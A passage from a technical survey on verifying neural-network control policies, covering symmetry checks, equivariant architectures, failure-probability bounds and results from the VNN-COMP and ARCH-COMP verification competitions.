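The product network has twice as many neurons as the policy, so the worst-case number of ReLU combinations rises from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. For the pendulum policy of Bacci and Parker, the exponent would rise from 128 to 256. The number of free inputs stays the same, because s determines g·s. The verifier needs to search only half of the state space, since a mirror-image pair gives the same comparison whichever state comes first.

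With four rotations, checking the quarter turn is enough, because a policy that is equivariant under a quarter turn is equivariant under any number of them. If the quarter turn has a probability gap of at most η, the half turn has a gap of at most 2η.

Plain interval arithmetic works poorly for this check. In the symmetric toy pendulum policy from the first section, the logit for pushing left at s and the logit for pushing right at g·s are both 2·ReLU(θ + ω). If θ + ω lies in [−0.3, 0.4], interval arithmetic bounds each logit by [0, 0.8] and their difference by [−0.8, 0.8], although the true difference is always zero. A mixed-integer solver finds the exact answer because it uses the same variables θ and ω in both copies of the policy.

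Existing verifiers can run the check with little new software. Boetius and Leue's general recipe adds two small networks with hand-set weights, one to generate the inputs to compare and one to test the outputs. The recipe fits symmetry, although symmetry isn't among their examples. For the pendulum, the generator is a single linear layer that turns (θ, ω) into (θ, ω, −θ, −ω). The test network computes δ minus the largest absolute difference between matched logits, using the identities max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and |a| = max(a, −a). The property holds if the combined network's output is never negative. Boetius and Leue note that specialised methods are still needed, so a property expressed this way may still be slow to verify.

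Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, built a product-network verifier that handles probabilities directly. They require that whenever a classifier is confident enough about an input, it puts certain related inputs in the same class. Confidence here means the highest softmax probability. They rewrite the probability of class i as

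p_i = σ(z_i − ln Σ e^(z_j)), summed over the other classes j,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With n classes, the logarithm lies between the largest of the other logits and that logit plus ln(n − 1). The verifier then replaces σ with 35 straight pieces. (In the lower bound on p_i, the paper prints ln(n − 1) with a plus sign. This must be a slip, because the lower bound would then exceed the upper one.)

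The rewriting is exact for two actions. For three, the bounds on a single probability can be 0.17 apart, which is too loose to establish a symmetry gap of 0.04. The limit of δ/2 derived above would work better.

The experiments of Athavale and colleagues, on networks of at most 50 neurons, give an idea of the running time. One property they checked, fairness, resembles symmetry in that changing a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity must not change the class. For a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the verifier took 26 seconds to find a violation at a confidence of 0.99 and 171 minutes to prove that there are none above 0.999. A symmetry check should be somewhat easier, because the fairness query also lets the other numerical inputs vary slightly between the two copies, but many policies have far more than 50 neurons.

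### Building the symmetry in

A designer can avoid most of this work by choosing a network that can't be asymmetric. van der Pol and colleagues constrain each layer's weight matrix W. Let L_g be the matrix that applies g to the layer's input and K_g the one that applies it to the output. For a set G of transformations, averaging

(1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g, summed over all g in G,

turns any W into a symmetric matrix and leaves a symmetric one unchanged.

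Suppose a layer multiplies x by −0.8 to get the logit for pushing left and by 1.0 to get the logit for pushing right. The mirrored version of these weights is (−1.0, 0.8), so the average is (−0.9, 0.9). Training then adjusts one number instead of two, and every value of it gives a symmetric layer. Stacking such layers gives a symmetric network if the functions between them also preserve the symmetry, as ReLU does when g only reorders the neurons.

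These networks learned faster than ordinary ones on CartPole, a grid world and the video game Pong. On Pong, they also learned faster than ordinary networks trained on mirrored data. The advantage was much smaller on Breakout, another video game.

Theile, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning*, leave the network alone and average its outputs. The agent transforms its observation in every possible way, runs the network on each version, converts the resulting action probabilities back to the original orientation and takes their mean:

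π̄(s)(a) = (1/|G|) Σ π(g·s)(g·a), summed over all g in G.

Applying a transformation to s only changes the order of the terms, so π̄ is equivariant. In the example above, π̄ pushes right at x = 1 with probability (0.741 + 0.701)/2 = 0.721 and left at x = −1 with the same probability.

The method works with any network, but it runs the network once per transformation, and a verifier has to handle all these copies at once. Averaging logits instead of probabilities would at least postpone softmax until the end. In the example, the averaged logit difference is (z(x) − z(−x))/2 = 0.95x, which is linear in x.

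Checking a network that is symmetric by design can still be worthwhile, because the code may contain a mistake. If a programmer flips the sign of θ but forgets to flip ω, the network will be symmetric under the wrong transformation.

### Encouraging symmetry in training

The alternatives to averaging are to train on transformed copies of the task or to penalise asymmetric outputs. Theile and colleagues compared all three methods. Their agent is a drone that must photograph target areas on a map, recharge when necessary and land. They trained it on ten maps, then tested it on the same maps rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and on ten new maps. The table gives the median of three agents for each method. The third column compares the number of steps with that of a hand-written heuristic.

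| Training method | Rotated maps: tasks solved | Rotated maps: steps against heuristic | New maps: target area covered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 26% more | 71% | 24 h |
| Rotated training maps | 100% | 14% fewer | 84% | 24 h |
| Averaging | 100% | 23% fewer | 86% | 60 h |
| Penalty | 100% | 19% fewer | 79% | 60 h |
| Averaging and penalty | 100% | 28% fewer | 78% | 60 h |

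All five kinds of agent solved every task on the original maps, so ordinary testing would not have revealed how badly the first one performs on rotated maps. The other four all solve the rotated maps, but only the two that use averaging are equivariant. The agent with the penalty needed 24% fewer steps than the heuristic on the original maps but only 19% fewer on the rotated ones. Equal performance does not prove equivariance. The agent trained on rotated maps performed equally well in every orientation, but its action probabilities differed clearly between orientations in the two states that Theile and colleagues examined closely.

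These results come from one task with three agents per method. Averaging made training take two and a half times as long. The best method depends on the goal, since adding the penalty to averaging gave the shortest routes on familiar maps but reduced coverage on new ones.

### When the task is only partly symmetric

A symmetric network can do harm if the task doesn't share its symmetry. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much harm in a test with pictures of three toy ducks. The network sees two pictures, the second showing the ducks rotated by a multiple of 45 degrees, and has to name the angle. Rotating both pictures together doesn't change the answer, so the researchers built a network whose output can't change either.

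They then altered the task so that the correct angle changes sign whenever the yellow duck is to the left of the orange one. Rotating both pictures can now change the correct answer, but the network must still give the same one. For angles of 0 and 180 degrees this doesn't matter, since reversing them has no effect. For the other six angles, the network can be right at most half the time. Its accuracy is therefore at most

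2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5%,

and the measured accuracy matched this limit. An ordinary network did better.

Wang and colleagues distinguish this from a harmless mismatch, which they call extrinsic equivariance. If a camera looks at a table from an angle, rotating the picture isn't the same as rotating the objects, and it produces a picture the camera would never take. So forcing the network to treat such pictures symmetrically doesn't conflict with any real case. It even improved accuracy, especially with little training data.

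A verifier, however, cannot use this kind of symmetry. A bound on the failure probability at s also holds at g·s only if the system itself behaves symmetrically, and a rotated picture that the camera can never take isn't a state of the system.

Some symmetries hold only approximately. Yu and Lee (2025), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, train policies for a drone with four rotors. Rotating the whole system about the vertical axis is an exact symmetry of their equations of motion. Mirroring the drone's turning motion is not. Let e be the difference between the drone's heading and the commanded one, M the turning force (strictly, a moment), J the drone's resistance to turning and α the angular acceleration of the commanded heading. Then

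acceleration of e = M/J − α.

Mirroring reverses e and M but leaves α unchanged, so the mirrored equation is wrong by 2α. Yu and Lee treat α as negligible and report that their symmetric policies learned faster and flew better than ordinary ones. This small error may not matter in training, but a proof has to account for it. Adding α to the state and reversing it too would make the symmetry exact, just as adding the draught to the pendulum's state did earlier.

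### Why one starting state can stand for another

Suppose that g is invertible and maps failure states to failure states and safe states to safe states. Suppose also that the policy is equivariant and that the dynamics respect g, so P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) = P(s, a, s′). Then p_k(s), the probability of failure within k steps from s, equals p_k(g·s).

The proof is by induction. If s is a failure state, so is g·s, and both probabilities are 1. If neither is a failure state, both probabilities are 0 for k = 0. For larger k,

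p_k(g·s) = Σ π(g·s)(g·a) · P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) · p_{k−1}(g·s′),

where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. Because g is invertible, going through all g·a and g·s′ is the same as going through all actions and states. The first two factors equal π(s)(a) and P(s, a, s′) by the conditions on the policy and the dynamics. The last equals p_{k−1}(s′) because the claim already holds for k − 1 steps. The sum is therefore p_k(s). Theile and colleagues state the corresponding result for returns: under an equivariant policy, s and g·s have the same value.

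All three conditions are necessary. For example, if a wall stands only to the right of a robot, the dynamics and the policy may be symmetric but the failure states are not, so mirror-image starts can have different risks.

Proofs of this kind can also be formalized in probabilistic relational Hoare logic, which Gilles Barthe and colleagues developed to check cryptographic proofs. Statements in this logic relate two programs. Here, the statement would be that if one system is in state s and the other in g·s before a step, they are still mirror images after it. The logic's rule for random draws requires a one-to-one matching of outcomes in which matched outcomes have equal probability. Matching each action a with g·a turns this rule into the equivariance condition. The rule for loops then extends the statement from one step to k. The condition on the neural network still needs a separate proof,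 for instance from a product network.

Some symmetries save much more work than others. A set of m transformations makes a finite model at most m times smaller. Bacci and Parker needed about 70 minutes to bound their pendulum policy's failure probability over six steps. An equivariant policy might have halved this time, but the time saved would not have covered even one more step, because the pendulum has three actions and the number of action sequences triples with every step. A continuous symmetry saves far more. If rotating a drone about the vertical axis leaves the problem unchanged, the verifier can fix the drone's heading and drop one dimension. On a grid with 100 values for the heading, this reduces the number of states by a factor of 100.

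### The cost of a small asymmetry

If a policy is only nearly equivariant, the failure probabilities at s and g·s are only nearly equal. Suppose the dynamics and failure states are exactly symmetric, and the total variation distance between π(g·s) and the mirrored π(s) is at most η for every state s.

The argument that used shared random draws to limit the damage from false observations also works here, with one agent starting at s and the other at g·s. In the example with x = 1, both agents use the same number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent at 1 pushes right if u is below 0.741, and the agent at −1 pushes left if u is below 0.701. Their actions fail to mirror each other only if u falls between the two thresholds, which has probability 0.04. In general, one can arrange the draws so that a mismatch has probability at most η.

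Without a mismatch, either both agents fail or neither does. The difference between their failure probabilities is therefore at most 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ, as before, and this is never more than kη:

|p_k(g·s) − p_k(s)| ≤ kη.

For η = 0.04 and k = 7, the limit on the difference in failure probability is 0.28, or 0.25 with the more exact formula. This is far too large for most purposes. If a verifier has proved that the agent fails from s with probability at most 0.01, the agent could still fail from g·s with probability 0.26. Keeping the difference below 0.01 over seven steps requires an η of about 0.0014, which means matching the logits to within about 0.003. Over 1,000 steps, η would have to be about 0.00001.

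The limit is pessimistic because it assumes that every mismatch decides whether the agent fails. Even so, a training penalty, which leaves a policy only nearly equivariant, will probably seldom be enough for a proof over many steps. It is better to average the policy's outputs before verifying it. For a mirror symmetry, this changes the action probabilities in any state by at most η/2, and the verifier can then treat mirror-image starting states as exactly equivalent.

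Small asymmetries in the dynamics can be harder to handle. If the environment is random and the next-state distributions differ by at most ζ in total variation distance, the same argument gives a limit of k(η + ζ). In a deterministic environment, however, a steady draught that moves the pole by a thousandth of a degree makes the two next states differ with certainty, so ζ is 1 and the limit is useless. The verifier then has to track sets of states that are slightly enlarged to allow for the drift.

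### One calculation for hundreds of path segments

*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) uses symmetry to verify vehicles that follow long plans, which consist of up to several hundred straight segments between obstacles. The verifier has to show that the vehicle never hits an obstacle, even though the vehicle starts from an uncertain position and doesn't follow the segments exactly. An ordinary tool computes the set of states the vehicle can reach on each segment in turn.

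SceneChecker describes each segment of a vehicle's planned path in its own coordinates, with the end of the segment at the origin and the segment along a fixed axis. If moving and rotating the system doesn't affect how it behaves, all segments of the same length look identical in these coordinates. The tool merges them into one segment, keeps the obstacles near each of them, and computes the reachable states once. It then converts the vehicle's possible states at the end of a segment to the next segment's coordinates and removes those it has already analyzed. If none are left and the reachable states touch no obstacle, the whole plan is safe.

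Merging can cause false alarms. A vehicle may swing wide to the right after a left turn and to the left after a right turn. Suppose one segment follows a left turn and has an obstacle on its left. The vehicle is in no danger there, but the merged segment combines that obstacle with the leftward swing from segments that follow right turns. The tool then splits the group in two and tries again. If it can't split a group any further, it returns "unknown".

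Symmetry under movement can reduce the work by more than a fixed factor. On a plan with 458 segments and a conventional controller, the tool had to calculate reachable states only once, because every later segment led only to states it had already covered. The proof for the car-following task described earlier succeeded for the same reason, since leaving out the absolute position allowed the sets of states to repeat.

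For one drone, Sibai and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, which another group had trained to imitate a slower controller. Its input was the drone's position and velocity relative to the planned path, so shifting the drone and the path together didn't change its commands. But the network wasn't symmetric under rotation, because rotating the drone and the path together didn't rotate its commands by the same angle.

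Sibai and colleagues repair the controller by rotating the drone's state into the segment's standard coordinates, running the network once and rotating its command back. Averaging would need one run for each transformation. The proof then applies to the repaired controller, which can behave differently from the original. It may also issue commands that the original never gave. The network outputs one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust, with pitch and roll at most 0.1 radians in either direction. If it outputs 0.1 for both, rotating the command by 45 degrees could require about 0.14 radians of one and none of the other.

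The table gives the time in minutes to verify the drone with the neural network. DryVR, an existing tool, computed the reachable states.

| Segments in plan | DryVR alone | SceneChecker, no merging | SceneChecker, movement only | SceneChecker, movement and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 | 11 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 458 | 46 | 132 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| 520 | 55 | 73 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

Sibai and colleagues report a speedup of more than 13 times on the longest plan, but this compares SceneChecker with its own slower mode. Against DryVR, the best speedups are about 10 times on that plan and 3 times on the other two. Adding rotational symmetry merged all the segments into one but caused more false alarms, and the repeated splitting made the tool slower on two of the three plans.

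The savings also shrank when the task was less symmetric. Gravity acts downward, so the tool couldn't merge segments that climb at different angles. On a plan with varying altitudes and a conventional controller, it took 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.9 for DryVR alone.

SceneChecker doesn't check that the transformations the user supplies are symmetries. Sibai and colleagues verified theirs by hand from the equations of motion. For systems that exist only as simulators, they suggest sampling, which can refute a symmetry but not prove it. A wrong transformation could therefore lead the tool to declare a dangerous plan safe. The results for the neural network also depend on DryVR, which works from simulations.

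The tool handles only deterministic controllers and never reports a counterexample. Extending it to softmax policies would require replacing the sets of reachable states with bounds on failure probabilities. The induction proof above would still justify merging segments, as long as the policy is exactly equivariant and each segment's obstacles move with the segment.

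## Which environments are used to test verification methods?

Researchers test verifiers on a small set of simulated tasks. The table describes eight of the most common ones in their usual form.

| Environment | State variables | Actions | Dynamics | Failure | Symmetry | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Height, speed | Hit the ball down, or wait | Gravity; each bounce loses energy | Ball stops bouncing | None | No |
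| Adaptive cruise control | Position, speed and acceleration of two cars | Acceleration | Acceleration follows the command with a lag | Gap too small | Shifting both cars along the road | No, the front car follows a script |
| Inverted pendulum | Angle, angular velocity | Push left, right or not at all; or any torque | Gravity tips the pole | Angle or speed leaves its permitted range | Mirroring | No |
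| CartPole | Position and velocity of the cart, angle and angular velocity of the pole | Push left or right | The cart's motion tilts the pole | Pole tips over or cart leaves the track | Mirroring | No |
| LunarLander | Position, velocity, angle, angular velocity, contact of each leg | Fire the main, left or right engine, or none | Gravity and thrust | Crash or flight out of bounds | Mirroring, if the terrain is mirrored too | No |
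| Dubins rejoin | Position, heading and speed of two aircraft | Turn, change speed | Each aircraft flies where it points | Follower gets too close to the leader or loses it | Moving and rotating both aircraft | No, the leader doesn't resist |
| ACAS Xu | Distance, two angles, two speeds | Five turn advisories | Two aircraft in a horizontal plane | Collision | Mirroring | No, the intruder usually flies straight |
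| VCAS | Relative altitude, climb rate, time until the paths cross, last advisory | Nine climb and descent advisories | Climb rate changes the altitude | Too little vertical separation | Swapping up and down | No, but the pilot's response varies |

None of the eight environments includes another agent with opposing goals. The symmetries are properties of the tasks, and a trained policy may not preserve them.

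### A car that keeps its distance

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests verifiers on closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe its version of adaptive cruise control. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, with rates of change

x′ = v, v′ = a, a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v².

Here c is the commanded acceleration, which the car reaches after a short lag, and the last term is air drag. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons computes c for the rear car. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the rear car's own speed, the distance to the front car and the difference in speed.

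The front car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 metres per second and brakes with c = −2 throughout. The rear car starts at about 30 metres per second. The gap must stay above 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the rear car's speed, for 5 seconds, or 50 decisions. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that it does, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

The proof does not show that the network brakes, because a car that never brakes would also pass. A rear car that holds the highest permitted starting speed, 30.2 metres per second, covers 151 metres in 5 seconds, while the front car covers about 139. If they start with the smallest gap, they end up 67 metres apart, and the required distance is about 52. The gap would become too small after about 6.6 seconds, so a horizon of 7 seconds would have tested whether the network brakes.

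### An aircraft that climbs or descends

VCAS, short for VerticalCAS, advises a pilot once per second how to avoid another aircraft that flies level. Let h be the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft, v the pilot's climb rate and τ the number of seconds until the two are no longer horizontally separated. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a, then after one second

h becomes h − v − a/2, v becomes v + a, and τ becomes τ − 1.

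The system consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The current network scores nine advisories. One is "clear of conflict", and the other eight form mirror-image pairs, such as "do not climb" and "do not descend". The strongest pair requires a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. (Sasaki and colleagues print "ft/s", which must be a slip, since 2,500 feet per second is more than twice the speed of sound.)

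After a new advisory to climb, a pilot may accelerate at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. Three choices at each of ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, sequences of accelerations. The full task covers all of them, but a tool may be limited to a pilot who always picks the middle value, or one who always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together.

At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below, the pilot is descending and τ is 25. The vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten steps. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, tested both kinds of pilot and got the same results.

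| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle pilot | Worst pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

Four of the five refutations would occur with any network. The strongest permitted upward acceleration is g/3, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. After two steps at that acceleration, h is h₀ − 2v − 21.5, where h₀ is its starting value. With h₀ = −133 and v = −28.5, this is −97.5, which already breaks the rule. At a descent of 25.5 feet per second, the same happens from h₀ = −129. Only the refutation at 22.5 feet per second could reflect a poor choice by the networks. Even in that case, the aircraft don't collide, because the test ends 15 seconds before their paths cross.

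The "worst" pilot picks the most harmful acceleration at each step, but a different acceleration could lead to a worse advisory later. A proof against this pilot therefore doesn't cover every pilot.

### Single queries in VNN-COMP

In VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers, each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The ACAS Xu benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. When researchers first tried these instances, some took days and some never finished. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The benchmark is now too easy to separate the best tools.

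A single query can also prove a property of a closed loop if the network includes the environment. In the cersyve benchmark, which covers control tasks with two to six state variables, each network combines the policy, the dynamics and a candidate safe region. The verifier has to show that the region contains no forbidden state and that the agent never leaves it, as with the inductive invariants described earlier.

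The 2025 results cover 12 instances.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All tools except one found at least five of the six counterexamples, but only two completed all six proofs. CORA lost 150 points for its one wrong answer, which gave it the lowest score.

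Another benchmark concerns the stability of a drone's controller. It uses a small ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so that verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 instances and refuted the other 12. The proofs apply to the approximated motion, and extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

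The 2026 competition again included ACAS Xu and cersyve. Thirteen tools took part, and alpha-beta-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) also describes a new version of the language for writing properties. The new version can express properties that apply the same network twice, such as symmetry. With the old version, someone had to join two copies of the policy by hand to check symmetry. The tools could read most of the benchmarks written in the new version.

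### Closed loops in ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP gives each tool a neural controller, the equations of motion, a set of starting states and a property of the whole run. Its 2026 edition reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025 and had four entrants. The table shows some results, with times in seconds. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
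| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 0.5 | Proved, 0.1 |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4.1 | Proved, 0.6 | Proved, 4.1 | Refuted, 0.03 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 | Proved, 135 | Not proved | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 | Proved, 22 | Proved, 7.6 | Proved, 33 |
| Drone with 12 state variables | Proved, 33 | Proved, 3,466 | Unknown | – |
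| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |

According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tools proved and refuted essentially the same instances as in 2025. The main change was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

The docking task has remained unsolved, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. A spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below 0.2 + 0.002054d metres per second, where d is the distance between them in metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The margin is also very small, so a slight over-approximation is enough to make the proof fail. At the nearest permitted start, d is about 99 and the limit is 0.403 metres per second, while the fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.396.

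CartPole is hard to verify because the pole and cart must settle almost exactly at the centre after 8 seconds and stay there for another 2. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to follow 500 decisions, and the tool's errors can grow at each one. CORA found a proof only after shrinking each side of the starting region to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume (0.4⁴).

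ARCH-COMP is only a partial test for reinforcement learning. Its descriptions mention reinforcement learning for two tasks, docking and navigation. Many of the other networks were trained to imitate an existing controller. All the controllers are deterministic and fairly small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

Marzari and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that multi-step verification of learned policies lacks standard benchmarks. ARCH-COMP has a stable set of closed-loop tasks, but none is suitable for comparing bounds on a softmax policy's failure probability, so the complaint is justified for probabilistic policies.

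### Mapping the unsafe region

Some verifiers look for the whole unsafe region, meaning every input that leads to a forbidden action, instead of stopping at the first such input. Marzari and colleagues compare four of these methods. One computes the region exactly, PREMAP approximates it with bounds on the network's output, and ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use sampling. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that a method finds.

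| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
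| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times faster than the exact method but missed 9% of the unsafe region. That can be a good tradeoff for deciding where to retrain a policy, but it isn't enough for a safety proof, because an input outside the reported region may still be unsafe.

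The sampling methods were faster still. RF-ProVe took a tenth of PREMAP's time on Dubins rejoin and covered more of the region. But the sampling methods' guarantees are probabilistic, and a small part of what they report as unsafe may be safe. Neither sampling method was always faster than the other. Marzari helped develop both, so an independent comparison would be useful.

In a separate comparison, Marzari and colleagues found that many tools had similar running times on ACAS Xu but widely different ones on policies for the other tasks. Success on ACAS Xu alone is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work well elsewhere. These tests check whether sensor noise can change a single decision, but they don't follow the agent over time, even on tasks like CartPole, where the danger develops over many steps.

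### Do these tasks need randomness?

Bacci and Parker list adversarial environments and symmetry breaking among the reasons for using probabilistic policies, but they test their method on the bouncing ball, cruise control and the pendulum. In all three, a single agent sees the full state and the environment responds to each action in only one way, so some deterministic policy is at least as safe as any probabilistic one, as explained earlier.

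The bounds are still valid, because the method takes a finished policy and its proof doesn't depend on why the policy is random. But the tasks may make the method look better than it would where randomness is essential. A well-trained pendulum policy can be almost deterministic in most states, so many of the possible action sequences have tiny probabilities, unlike in a game where the best policy keeps choosing between two actions with equal probability.

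VCAS does contain a symmetry to break. Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same altitude and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". Swapping up and down leaves this state unchanged. "Clear of conflict" is the only advisory that the swap also leaves unchanged, so a deterministic policy that respects the symmetry would have to give it, even though the aircraft are on a collision course. The competition never tests this state, because its runs start with the intruder well below. Even if it did, randomness wouldn't be necessary, because the intruder doesn't react and a policy that always climbs in this state would work.

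### Games and protocols

Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors require random choices but have only one state. A policy for either game is therefore just a list of probabilities, and a short calculation gives its exploitability.

Kuhn poker is a standard small example of a card game with hidden information. It has three cards, and each player receives one. A player with the lowest card should sometimes bluff, but not always, or the opponent will learn to call. The first player can face only six decisions, so a program can run the policy's network six times and compute the opponent's best response exactly. When both players play perfectly, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per round, which gives a reference value for measuring the policy's exploitability.

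Board games such as Go have opponents too, but they don't require randomness and are far too large for this exact calculation.

Some of the methods described earlier handle several agents or an attacker, but none of these checks a trained probabilistic policy against an opponent. Marzari and Marchesini's box-pushing agents cooperate, Gross and colleagues' taxi policy is deterministic, and Yan and colleagues compute a strategy for pursuit games instead of checking a trained one.

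For symmetry breaking, the model checker PRISM has a benchmark suite with several randomised protocols, including Itai and Rodeh's leader election. The protocols' designers chose the probabilities by hand, but a tester could replace them with a softmax policy. If two processors each volunteer with probability p, the expected number of phases is

1 / (2p(1 − p)).

The average number of phases is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 2.08 at p = 0.4 or 0.6. A verifier that proves p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore guarantees an average of at most about 2.08 phases, which the tester can compare with the best possible value of 2. Bacci and Parker's software already builds on PRISM, which should make such a test easier to set up.

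Card games and protocols have finitely many states, so a program can evaluate the policy in each one, as in Gross and Spieker's work. The control tasks have continuous states but no opponent or identical agents. A benchmark that combines continuous states with an opponent and identical agents would reveal problems that neither kind of task shows.

The doorway robots from an earlier section could serve as a test environment. Suppose their positions are continuous, and a verifier has proved that each robot goes with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12 in every state near the door. The chance of a collision is then at most 0.12/(2 − 0.12), or about 0.064. But an interval Markov decision process with a separate range for each joint outcome gives a looser bound.

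| Outcome of a round | Possible probability | Worst case in the interval model |
|---|---|---|
| Both go and collide | 0.0064 to 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Both wait and try again | 0.7744 to 0.8464 | 0.8384 |
| One goes through | 0.1472 to 0.2112 | 0.1472 |

The bound is 0.0144/(1 − 0.8384), or about 0.089. No pair of robots can have both of these probabilities, because robots that collide with probability 0.0144 must each go with probability 0.12, and then they both wait with probability 0.7744, not 0.8384. The interval model does not account for this connection, a problem that a single-agent task would never reveal.

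### What a fair comparison has to fix

Two verifiers are comparable only if they check the same network. ARCH-COMP's navigation task includes two networks with the same architecture and goal, but only one was trained robustly. CORA verified the robustly trained network in 2.3 seconds and the other in 412 seconds. A researcher who trains a new network for each verifier could easily mistake a difference between the networks for a difference between the verifiers.

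The size of the starting region matters just as much. JuliaReach couldn't verify the drone with 12 state variables from the full region, but it took 10 seconds for a region 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, which has a trillionth of the volume. So the 10 seconds are not comparable with the 33 seconds CORA needed for the full region.

The horizon and the property need to match too. Bacci and Parker's cruise-control bounds cover seven decisions and concern crashes, while ARCH-COMP's version covers 50 and requires a safe distance. The pendulum tasks differ even more. Bacci and Parker count a pole that leaves its safe range as a failure. ARCH-COMP starts the pole at 57 to 67 degrees from upright and requires it to lean between 0 and 57 degrees from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The lean must always be to the same side, so this version isn't mirror-symmetric.

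immrax refuted the pendulum property that the other three tools proved, but both results are correct because immrax analyzed a different version of the problem. In the standard version, the controller holds each command for 0.05 seconds. In the version immrax analyzed, the controller updates its command continuously, and the pole takes too long to reach the permitted range.

The time limit affects which methods look successful. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to verify the drone, which would have counted as a failure under the 116-second limit for ACAS Xu. Times also depend on the computer. *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026) explains that participants submit their software with everything it needs to run, and the organisers run all of it on the same hardware.

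Even the treatment of rounding errors can change a ranking. A counterexample close to the boundary may break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice for this reason, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that miss a violation by up to a millionth. The second rule raised the number of answers judged wrong from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. On one image benchmark, NNV dropped from first place to last because 19 of its proofs counted as wrong under that rule.

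In 2026 the organisers allowed a tolerance of 0.0001 for the network's outputs but none for its inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tool still earns points for a counterexample that is valid only within this tolerance, but such a counterexample can't be used to prove another tool wrong.

For probabilistic policies, a comparison must also specify whether the agent samples its action or takes the most probable one. It should include a reference value for the failure probability, because a smaller valid upper bound can come from either a safer policy or a better verifier. The exact values from sampled starting states, suggested earlier for the pendulum, would work as this reference.
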